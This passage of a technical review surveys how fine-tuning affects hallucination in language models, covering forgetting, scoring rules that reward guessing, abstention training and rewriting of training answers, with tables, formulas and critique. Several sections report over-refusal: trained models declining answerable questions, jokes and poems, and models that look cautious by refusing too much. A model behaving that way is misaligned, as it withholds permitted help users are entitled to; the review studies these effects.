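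If the model does not need the new facts, freezing some of its parameters is simpler. Training only the attention layers taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts, so there was little to interfere with the old ones. Training only parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between, and the more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it lost. Larger models may need more of their parameters frozen. For the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues say in an appendix that training all the attention weights is not restrictive enough and that only one of the attention matrices should change.

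Adding unrelated text to the training data can also reduce forgetting. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) studied facts that a model learns in one round of fine-tuning and forgets in the next. Mixing in random word sequences or ordinary pre-training text reduced this forgetting more than repeating the old facts did. Random words contain none of the old facts, so the benefit must come from a change in how the model stores facts. The paper found that the model stored facts in earlier layers than usual and across more layers.

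Kaplan and colleagues tested their two remedies on realistic instruction data by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They measured accuracy on 229 facts that the model had reliably known before fine-tuning and that related to material in the dataset. They also had another model compare the fine-tuned model's responses to 200 instructions with reference answers.

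| Method | Drop from highest accuracy (points) | Change from start of training (points) | Responses preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.4 | −2.6 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 1.7 | +3.1 | 52.3 |
| Training only attention layers | 0.9 | +4.3 | 47.2 |

The drops look larger than the actual loss because Kaplan and colleagues measured all three from the highest accuracy in any run, 86.9%. Compared with its own starting point, the ordinarily trained model lost only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 facts. Ordinary fine-tuning also produced that highest accuracy, after three passes through the data, before falling to 80.3% after the fourth. Stopping after the third pass would have preserved the facts just as well as either remedy, though possibly with slightly worse responses. Differences of one or two points in the last column are small enough to be noise. The test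 suggests that both remedies work on ordinary instruction data, but also that the damage from such data can be small.

### Invented answers about unfamiliar people and places

Interference explains how a model forgets a fact, but a model can also make up answers about people it has never encountered, without forgetting anything. Zucchet and colleagues observed this during pre-training, before any fine-tuning on new people, by testing a model on 16,000 people who did not appear in its training data. As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about these unseen people. Its loss on them was higher than that of an ideal model that predicted answers using only how common each one was. It was still less confident about them than about people it had learned about, so its confidence partly indicated which answers were made up.

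The associative memory shows how this can happen. If a place $n$ was never stored and the answer vectors are perpendicular, the score of each answer is the total overlap between $n$ and the stored places with that answer:

$$s_y(n) = \sum_{x:\, f(x)=y} \langle k_x, k_n\rangle.$$

Suppose an unfamiliar village has an overlap of 0.6 with each of three Italian towns and 0.3 with each of two Greek ones. Italy scores 1.8 and Greece 0.6, so the memory returns "Italy". All five stored facts are intact, and nothing in the calculation indicates that the village was never stored.

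Similarity can therefore determine which answer a model invents, but not whether the model gives that answer or says that it doesn't know. The behaviour-cloning argument is about that choice, which Kang and colleagues changed by training a model to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions.

Kaplan and colleagues' evidence against a habit of answering learned by imitation does not settle this point, because their held-out tests cover only facts the model already knew. A model could pass all of them and still make up an answer to every unfamiliar question. Self-distillation might preserve this behaviour, since it keeps a model's answers close to its teacher's, including any the teacher makes up.

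## Instruction data without examples of declining to answer

A dataset can teach a model to guess even if every answer in it is correct and the model already knew them all. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on fifty such birthplace questions, and the model starts with a probability $r$ of declining to answer. It can produce a target only if it doesn't decline, so each example contributes

$$-\log(1-r) - \log p(\text{town} \mid \text{not declining})$$

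to the loss. The first term is lowest when $r$ is zero, and nothing in the dataset ever pushes $r$ up. The model could in principle stop declining only on familiar names, but none of the examples shows it that it should go on declining on unfamiliar ones.

In practice, the effect varies between models and kinds of question. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, gave questions with no true answer to three base models and to versions fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and told them they could refuse. On one set of questions, fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate from 18.9% to 5.2% in the smallest model and from 28.0% to 12.2% in the largest, but raised it from 17.0% to 34.8% in the middle one. *AbstentionBench* tracks Tülu 3, an openly documented model, through its stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning made it abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question, but much less when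 the context lacked a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much of a drug to give it. *AbstentionBench* suggests that the training data contained too few prompts like this, but did not test this explanation by adding more.

### Why guessing earns a higher score

Developers also judge models by tests, and most tests favour guessing. When a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0, the same as "I don't know", guessing never loses. Kalai and colleagues propose taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. A model whose best guess has a probability $p$ of being right then earns an average of

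$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

by answering, which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

The two models in the earlier example each know 60 of 100 answers. If each error carries a penalty of 1 point, the guessing model's 36 errors reduce its score from 64 to 28, while the abstaining model stays at 60. Since only one guess in ten is right, any penalty above a ninth of a point would put the abstaining model ahead.

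Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer with invented facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that one more hallucination test would change little while the main tests reward guessing. They want the existing tests to state the penalty for wrong answers in each question, so that a single model can adapt to it. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses more often does best when the penalty is low, and one that abstains more often does best when it is high.

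This argument concerns which behaviour scores best, and the paper does not train models under different scoring rules. Kang and colleagues' reward experiment partly addresses this, since giving 2 points for a right answer and minus 3 for a wrong one is the same rule with a threshold of 60%. A penalty also helps only if a model can estimate its own chance of being right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

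### Labelling what the model knows

R-Tuning adds the missing examples by first testing the model on its training questions. Zhang and colleagues asked the model each question once and compared its answer with the reference. They kept the correct answer in every training example and added a question about whether the model was sure. The target ended with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. For the provincial doctor whose birthplace the model cannot recall, the target would be the correct village followed by "I am unsure".

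The model therefore still learns to reproduce answers it does not know, and R-Tuning may do the same damage to stored facts as ordinary training on such answers. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) does this with "I don't know" and extends the approach to prompts that include retrieved passages. Kang and colleagues also replaced the answers in their relabelling experiment, in which a model learned to decline unfamiliar questions.

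At test time, Zhang and colleagues combined the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure" into one confidence value and ranked all the answers by it. They scored the ranking by average precision,

$$\text{AP} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(R(k) - R(k-1)\big)\,P(k),$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of the $k$ most confident answers that are right, and $R(k)$ is the share of all right answers found among them. If two of four answers are right and the model ranks them at the top, the score is 1. If it ranks them at the bottom, the score is about 0.42, although accuracy is 50% in both cases.

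R-Tuning had higher average precision than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. These covered three models and two datasets, with test questions on both the training subjects and new ones. On the training subjects in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the gains were below half a point, but on those in the MMLU exam, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 out of 100 instead of 51.9. Average precision also rises with accuracy, so these gains don't come only from better judgement about what the model knows.

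On three sets of unanswerable questions, the R-Tuned models refused 87% to 99% of the questions, while the ordinarily tuned models refused at most 35%. However, because the sets contained no answerable questions, a model that refused every question would have scored 100%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried labelling the questions without checking any answers. They asked the model each question ten times and calculated the entropy of its answers,

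$$u = -\sum_j p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q),$$

where $p(a_j \mid q)$ is how often answer $a_j$ came up. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give 2.3. They marked the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure. This version beat the original in 8 of the 12 comparisons, which is surprising because consistent answers can be wrong. A model that names the same wrong town ten times would learn to say that it is sure.

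### Recognising an insufficient passage

A model also has reason to decline when the passage it is given lacks the answer, and developers can build examples of this without testing what the model knows. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) used ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions divided into more specific ones, each with its own passage, and swapped passages between related questions. For example, a question about the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 might get a passage about the 1905 theory of the effect, which looks relevant but doesn't answer the question.

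Their method, Uncertainty-and-Sensitivity-Aware Tuning, has two stages. In stage 1, the model is trained on 1,292 pairs of questions and passages, half of them mismatched, and learns to reply only "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". Stage 2 restores its ability to answer, using 300 questions with sufficient passages from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The table shows accuracy on answerable questions and then on unanswerable ones, for which the right response is "Not Provided".

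| Training | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 / 58.3 | 85.1 / 63.0 | 86.1 / 74.1 |
| Stage 1 only | 52.4 / 84.4 | 77.5 / 75.8 | 76.1 / 86.2 |
| Stage 1, then ordinary HotpotQA examples | 77.0 / 20.9 | 87.1 / 52.4 | 91.3 / 20.8 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 79.7 / 93.0 | 87.3 / 75.3 | 87.6 / 81.2 |

Training on ordinary HotpotQA examples undid stage 1 and left all three models worse at declining than they had been at the start. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the models learned to ignore the instruction to reply "Not Provided" if the passage was insufficient, because every passage was sufficient and the instruction never affected the right answer. But when they trained the original Llama 2 on the same 300 examples without stage 1, its accuracy on unanswerable questions stayed at 58.3%.

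Stage 2 adds instructions that do change the answer, such as which tense to use or how long to make it. GPT-4 wrote each answer, checked it against all the instructions, and repeated this until the answer met them. After stage 2, Llama 2 declined to answer 93.0% of unanswerable questions, although that stage's data contained none. A dataset without refusals can therefore preserve a model's ability to refuse, provided it trains the model to follow the instruction to refuse. The training conversations also include GPT-4's checks, so the extra instructions may not fully explain this result.

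The method also makes models refuse questions they should answer, which is known as over-refusal. Llama 2's wrong answers to answerable questions fell from 8.5% to 1.4%, but its needless refusals rose from 12.2% to 18.9%. The newer Gemma 3 12B became more accurate on unanswerable questions, rising from 57.4% to 79.9%, but less accurate on answerable ones, falling from 94.2% to 84.7%. The test questions came from ASQA, which favours models trained on it. Some of the benefit carried over to questions without a passage, and Llama 2's average precision on ParaRel rose from 43.4 to 54.7.

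### Reinforcement learning on problems that all have answers

Training only on answerable problems reduced refusals more consistently in reinforcement learning than in the supervised experiments. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. This reward uses the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues criticise as a training signal. After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

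To counter this, Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini make solvable problems unsolvable. It could delete a condition, make one vague, add an impossible one, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. For example, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". The researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with such versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. The table shows percentages after training on answerable problems only and after training on the 10% mixture.

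| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | School maths correct | Competition maths (AMC 2023) correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |

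The reward can also encourage models to refuse problems that are merely hard. Let $q$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and $p$ the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Refusing earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)p$, so refusing pays when

$$p < \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

If the model cannot distinguish unanswerable problems from answerable ones, $q$ is the share of unanswerable problems in the training data. When that share is 1%, refusing is better than answering only if the model's chance of solving the problem is below about 1%. The threshold rises to 11% when the share is 10%, and when the share is 50%, refusing is better unless the model is certain to be right.

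Other mixtures fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B's average refusal rate on unanswerable questions stayed below 20% when 1% of the training problems were unanswerable, then reached about 80% at 10% and 95% at 50%. At 50%, its average accuracy on answerable problems was about 45%, down from 55%. Accuracy does not distinguish refusals from mistakes, so needless refusals may account for only part of this loss. Errors in the training examples may also have contributed, since two of the researchers reviewed 300 of o3-mini's edits and judged only 87% to be correct.

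Song and colleagues conclude from results on factual questions, such as where all aliens live, that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But their answerable test questions were all about maths, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored just as well. The small Qwen maths model learned little from the 10% mixture, perhaps because it refused too rarely at first and reinforcement learning can reward a refusal only when the model produces one. After training on the 30% mixture, it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions.

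### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Models trained to reason at length have the same problem. *AbstentionBench* compares two of them, s1.1 and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in maths and science. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate but no better at abstaining. It often expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

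Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often this happens. They took questions that lack necessary information from an existing missing-premise dataset and from four parts of *AbstentionBench*, and used an AI judge to check whether a model's reasoning mentioned the gap and whether its final answer declined. They then calculated

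$$\text{A@D} = \frac{\text{responses that note the gap and abstain}}{\text{responses that note the gap}}.$$

A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek noted the missing information in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%, which gives an A@D (the rate of abstention when the gap is detected) of 41%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking noted it in 52.9% of cases and abstained in 21.1%. Both models answered in more than half of the cases where they had noted the gap, so a failure to detect it can't explain those answers.

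Gu and colleagues trained the models to write down whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If the model writes that the question is unanswerable, it has to stop and decline. Training began with 1,091 examples of this format, followed by reinforcement learning. A needless refusal lost the model 1 point, whereas Song and colleagues gave it 0. With this penalty, refusing gains points on average only if the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. The table gives the results for the DeepSeek model in per cent.

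| Method | Gap noticed | Abstained | Answerable questions answered | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.3 | 18.6 | 100.0 | 91.8 |
| Instruction to check for missing information | 56.5 | 52.7 | 99.6 | 89.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same penalty | 64.7 | 52.7 | 99.4 | 90.3 |
| Judging first, then solving | 88.7 | 88.5 | 92.4 | 86.8 |

When the model first judged whether a question was answerable, it abstained almost as often as it noticed a gap, as one would expect from a format that makes it stop once it has judged a question unanswerable. The rise in detection from 45.3% to 88.7% is more impressive, but it did not carry over fully to Qwen3, which noticed 72.9% of the gaps after training and 72.8% with the written instruction alone.

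For Qwen3, the instruction may therefore be the better choice. The model abstained on 65.8% of questions that lacked necessary information when given the instruction and 72.4% after training, but the share of answerable questions it answered was 98.8% with the instruction and 94.7% after training. If 100 of 1,000 questions lacked necessary information, training would prevent about 7 unsupported answers and cause about 37 needless refusals. In medicine, where Gu and colleagues see the greatest need, an unsupported answer might do enough harm to justify the extra refusals.

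Developers can also intervene while a model is reasoning, without retraining it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) proposes such a method because earlier techniques for controlling reasoning were designed on the assumption that every question had an answer.

### Invented concepts and the cost of caution

Larger models are not reliably better at declining. *AbstentionBench* covers 20 datasets and finds almost no benefit from size, though its models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 21 models, some of them newer, on more than 60,000 invented concepts. They recombined parts of real names into new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those absent from a text collection of over two trillion tokens. They asked the models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated.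 For some of these models, the table shows the percentage of questions about invented concepts that they failed to decline.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7 | 33.2 | 20.9 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |

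Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always recognised an invented term when asked whether it existed, but when asked what one meant, it gave an explanation in about a third of cases. Asking what a term means implies that it exists, and models tend to accept this. But some of these explanations are reasonable. For example, anyone who knows that levamisole is a drug could work out what the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" would mean. The benchmark counts any such explanation as a hallucination unless the model hedges.

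The results probably also apply to real but obscure subjects. Across models and types of question, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those on rare real concepts, but only at 0.32 with those on common ones. Fine-tuning for a specialist field had no consistent effect. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B failed to decline 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model, but medical and legal versions of Mistral did worse than the original.

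The newest models in this test are from 2025, and later ones may do better. The more recent models in Sinha and McDonald's radiology test, for instance, declined most unanswerable questions. Web search also helps. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with search often decline questions about invented concepts, probably because they find no matching pages. Search is less useful for rare subjects, where it finds a few poor matches, and some hospitals and companies cannot allow it.

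A low hallucination rate may also reflect a general tendency to decline questions. The models that declined most often on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to decline more questions about common real ones. Users then lose answers the model could have given. A test for hallucination therefore needs answerable questions of the same kind, or it will favour models that refuse too much.

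Refusals can contain hallucinations too. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that declined to answer and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about related subjects. Of those 23, 11 (17% of all the refusals) included a claim that was false or referred to something that doesn't exist. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. The benchmark counts all 11 as successful abstentions, so the hallucination rates in the table leave out these errors. Training data that adds "I don't know" to more answers would not prevent them, because a model can decline to answer a question and then make up claims about a related subject.

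## Rewriting instruction data to match what the model knows

If training on facts a model does not know teaches it to guess, developers can take those facts out of the targets. Becker and colleagues call this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. Let $K$ be everything the base model knows and $C(y \mid x)$ the claims that a target $y$ makes beyond what its prompt $x$ supplies. The aim is to replace each target with a version $y^*$ for which

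$$C(y^* \mid x) \subseteq K.$$

Nobody can list what is in $K$. A model may answer one question about a fact correctly and another wrongly, so developers must estimate its knowledge from its behaviour, and methods differ mainly in how they do this. Knowledge in this sense can also be false, since a model can consistently repeat a falsehood. Self-distillation avoids the estimate by limiting how much a model's answers can change, but it leaves the unknown facts in the training data.

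### Using the model's own answers

The simplest way to estimate what a model knows is to treat whatever the base model writes as known. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, first tried this on biographies with Llama 2 7B. The model's biographies scored 39.1 on FActScore without retrieval and 55.4 with retrieved passages. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of biographies. The copy trained on the biographies written without retrieval scored 37.9, higher than the 35.7 scored by the copy trained on the more accurate set.

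A gap of 2.2 points on 183 test biographies is weak evidence. The gap was much larger with preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training the model to prefer the retrieval-based biographies to its own lowered its score to 23.5. Training it to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies raised the score to 41.6, although FActScore was used both to choose those pairs and to measure the result.

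FLAME extends the idea to ordinary instruction data in four steps:

1. A fine-tuned model judges whether each instruction needs a factual answer. A brief history of coffee does, but a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not.
2. For each factual instruction, software finds the five most similar instructions in the dataset and puts them in a prompt with their human answers.
3. The base model writes ten answers after these demonstrations, and they become the new targets.
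4. The other instructions keep their human answers.

With Llama 2 70B and 3,200 examples from Open Assistant, rewriting the instruction data raised FActScore on biographies from 44.7 to 49.5. False claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, and true ones from 21.1 to 19.9. On another set of factual questions, the score hardly changed. The base model reached 53.1 on biographies with five demonstrations and no fine-tuning, so even the improved training lowered accuracy somewhat.

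FLAME has two weaknesses. The model's own answers contain false claims, which go into the training data unchecked, and the data leaves out any fact that the model knows but did not write. The first weakness is probably worse in small models, which make more mistakes.

### Removing claims the model finds improbable

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, start from the human answers and cut claims from them. Their method, UNIT, scores each claim by how strongly the model prefers it to rival claims. For every token $t$ in a claim, it lists the model's most probable alternatives. A second model then sorts them into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it, and those that say something unrelated. The scores are

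$$\text{CCP}(t) = \frac{\sum_{\text{same meaning}} P}{\sum_{\text{same meaning or contradicting}} P}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = 1 - \prod_t \text{CCP}(t).$$

Suppose that after "Marie Curie was born in", a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5, "Paris" 0.1 and "1867" 0.4. The calculation excludes "1867" because a year is not an alternative to a city, so the score for "Warsaw" is $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$. If no other token in the claim has a likely alternative, the claim's uncertainty is 0.17. For the provincial doctor, the right village might have a probability of 0.02 and other places a combined 0.38, which gives an uncertainty of 0.95.

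UNIT labels the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset as unfamiliar, and a language model rewrites each answer from the claims that remain. The cutoff removes a quarter of the claims regardless of how many the model knows.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on mixtures of long human-written answers. Cutting uncertain claims from the training answers raised the share of supported claims in the models' answers in all 32 comparisons. When the training data included the full set of specialist answers, the cuts raised Llama's share on biographies from 50.2% to 70.5% and Qwen's from 49.6% to 54.4%. The models' answers also became less informative in all 16 Llama comparisons and in 5 of the 16 Qwen comparisons. However, GPT-4o judged informativeness and was told to ignore truth, so it counted false details as information, and part of the measured loss came from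 removing errors.

A second version of UNIT keeps every claim and adds a note to the target response listing the uncertain ones. Models trained this way flagged their own false claims with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 55%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Even the best possible cutoff on the uncertainty score rarely reached 65%. The score is poor at identifying false claims, but that matters less when the aim is to find unfamiliar claims in answers that are mostly true.

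### Checking claims by evidence and by recall

Becker and colleagues propose two further methods. The first, Evidence Rewrite, fixes FLAME's first weakness by checking the model's own answers. The base model answers a factual prompt and then expands its answer. GPT-4o mini splits the result into claims, compares each one with Wikipedia passages, and writes a new target from the supported claims. If too little is left, the target becomes a refusal. The model's lucky guesses still get through, because the check only tests whether a claim is supported.

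Recall Rewrite goes back to the human answers and does not check whether they are true. GPT-5 mini splits each answer into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge. The others go through the recall test described earlier, in which the base model answers five questions, here written by GPT-5 mini, twice each. If $e_j$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of supporting and contradicting answers to question $j$, the claim counts as known when

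$$|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}| \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad |\{j : d_j \ge 1\}| \le 2.$$

One claim in the data was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Qwen3-4B-Base gave these answers:

| Question | Supporting answers | Contradicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 (Lwów) |
| B | 1 | 1 (Kraków) |
| C | 1 | 1 (Lublin) |
| D | 2 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 0 |

All five questions produced a supporting answer, so the claim met the first condition. Three also produced a contradicting answer, one more than the rule allows, so Recall Rewrite removed the claim, even though nine of the ten answers gave the right year. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed with four supporting answers and no contradicting ones, apparently because its questions mentioned Kraków. Whether Recall Rewrite keeps a claim can therefore depend on how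 GPT-5 mini words the questions.

The rule is still much stricter than requiring a few right answers. If a model knew nothing about a claim and picked at random between two possible answers each time, it would give at least one supporting answer to two or more questions 98% of the time. To pass the second condition as well, it would have to answer at least three questions correctly both times, which would happen only about 10% of the time. Real answers to similar questions are less independent than these random picks, so a model that happens to favour the right answer would pass more often.

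Recall Rewrite also removes true claims on purpose. One human answer correctly gave dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. All ten of the model's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the rewritten answer leaves the figure out. Across the dataset, the rewriting shortened the average answer from 18.5 claims to 16.5 and turned 302 of 3,467 answers into refusals.

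### Results for Qwen 3 4B

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the original Open Assistant answers and on the output of each method. They tested the models on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, here a set of 500 people, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

| Training data | Biographies declined | Supported claims in biographies | Biography claims supported (%) | FActScore, biographies | WildHalu claims supported (%) |
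|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 76.6 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 73.0 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 | 43.1 | 81.2 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3 | 39.9 | 80.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 | 76.4 | 84.2 |

Because this version of FActScore counts refusals as fully supported, the averages for the biographies that the Recall Rewrite model and the ordinary one actually wrote are much closer:

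$$\frac{500 \times 76.4 - 252 \times 100}{248} \approx 52, \qquad \frac{500 \times 34.1 - 4 \times 100}{496} \approx 34.$$

Even a gain of 18 or 19 points overstates the improvement, because the Recall Rewrite model may have written about easier people. Becker and colleagues' results for the 248 people both models wrote about confirm this. On those people, the ordinarily trained model averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones, so 49% of its claims were true, compared with 36% over all its biographies. The Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56% true. About 12 points of the 20-point rise in the share of true claims therefore come from a change in which people the model writes about, and 8 from a change in what it writes about them.

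Declining was usually the right choice. By subtraction, the ordinary model made about 1,400 true claims and 5,100 false ones about people it described but the other model declined to describe. It described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest. Only one of its biographies of these people, that of the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was at least 70% correct. The refusals were less accurate on WildHalu. The other model declined to describe Lovenox, a drug against blood clots, although all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were correct.

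UNIT arguably has the best trade-off in the table. Its model made roughly 2,900 fewer false claims than the ordinary one and only 18 fewer supported ones, with almost no refusals. FLAME did not help, although it did in Lin and colleagues' experiment with a much larger model.

Much of Recall Rewrite's effect comes from the refusals in its training data. When Becker and colleagues kept the same claim filter but used 100 training refusals instead of 302, the model declined to write 66 biographies instead of 252, and its share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's. The headline figure therefore combines the effects of removing unknown claims and adding refusals.

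### Varying only the share of known claims

To separate the two changes, Becker and colleagues built three versions of the data, each with the same prompts, 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The versions differed only in whether all, half or none of the claims needing knowledge that remained in the answers were known to the model.

| Known claims (%) | Claims per training answer | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Claims supported (%) | FActScore |
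|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 | 69.9 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 | 38.7 |
| 0 | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 | 38.4 |

The model trained only on known claims was the most accurate. Without refusals, its biographies averaged about 47, compared with 37 and 38 for the other two. All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the first declined many biographies. If a model's other training answers assert things it doesn't know, the training data doesn't consistently link not knowing with declining. This fits Kang and colleagues' experiment, in which a model learned to decline unfamiliar questions only when the training refusals matched what it did not know.

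The last two rows are nearly equal, which is harder to explain. If every unknown claim taught the model to guess a little more, training on only unknown claims should do more harm than training on answers where half the claims are unknown. Perhaps half is already enough to teach the model to guess. The answers with only unknown claims were also the shortest, and shorter answers tend to be more accurate, which could hide some additional harm.

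About four-fifths of the knowledge claims in the ordinarily trained model's training data were known, yet only 36.0% of its biography claims were supported, compared with 39.1% for the model trained on no known claims. The ordinarily trained model also had a larger dataset, with longer answers that had not been rewritten. The share of known claims matters, but developers also change other features of a dataset when they rewrite it.

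### Larger datasets and later training

More instruction data does not solve the problem by itself. When the same base model was trained on the much larger Tülu 3 dataset, it declined to write only one biography, and 34.4% of its claims were supported, slightly less than with Open Assistant. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen 3 4B declined 243 biographies, about as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made 6,100 supported claims compared with that model's 2,561. Alibaba's version also had later stages of training on different data, so the comparison does not show which part of its training helped.

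The Allen Institute for AI released a version of its open model OLMo 3 7B after each training stage, so the model can be examined more closely. The table compares these versions with two models that Becker and colleagues trained from the same base model.

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Biographies declined | Supported claims in biographies | Biography claims supported (%) | WildHalu claims supported (%) |
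|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7 | 77.9 |
| Official, after preference optimisation | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7 | 76.6 |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8 | 78.5 |
| Open Assistant, original answers | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3 | 77.9 |
| Open Assistant, Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3 | 82.7 |

Recall Rewrite beats every official version on WildHalu. On biographies, the final official version is more accurate than Recall Rewrite and makes more supported claims. Later training can evidently teach a model to decline to answer without shortening its other answers as much. Nobody has yet tested whether rewriting the data before the later training stages would combine the benefits of both.

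### Lost detail, cost and the teacher model

The most serious objection to Recall Rewrite is that it also removes true details. On the 248 people that both Qwen models described, it removed 7.6 false claims per biography but also 4.4 true ones. A reader who can check facts might prefer the longer version, but someone who relies on the answer without checking it is probably better off with the shorter one, since more than half of what the ordinary model wrote about these people was false.

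Cost is a smaller concern. Using GPT-5 mini for the whole dataset cost $43.98, or about 1.3 cents per example, so a million examples would cost roughly $13,000, plus the cost of running the base model. Repeating the process for another base model would require new answers, judgements and rewritten targets, but it could reuse the claims and questions, which account for two-thirds of the GPT-5 mini cost.

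Using GPT-5 mini as the teacher model raises two concerns. First, the trained model may improve because it imitates the teacher's wording. The test with different shares of known claims largely addresses this concern, because the teacher rewrote the answers in all three versions. Second, the teacher makes mistakes. In 7 of the 302 cases where it replaced an answer with a refusal, it had not removed any claims. One of these was a simple logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza. In 114 cases, it had removed at most a quarter of the knowledge claims, and 64 of these answers contained code.

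Such mistakes carry over to the trained model. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing, and these refusals account for its entire drop in score. Its average over four tests of general ability fell only from 69.8 to 68.9. Forbidding refusals when the teacher has removed nothing would prevent some of the bad targets.

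### Reading knowledge from hidden states

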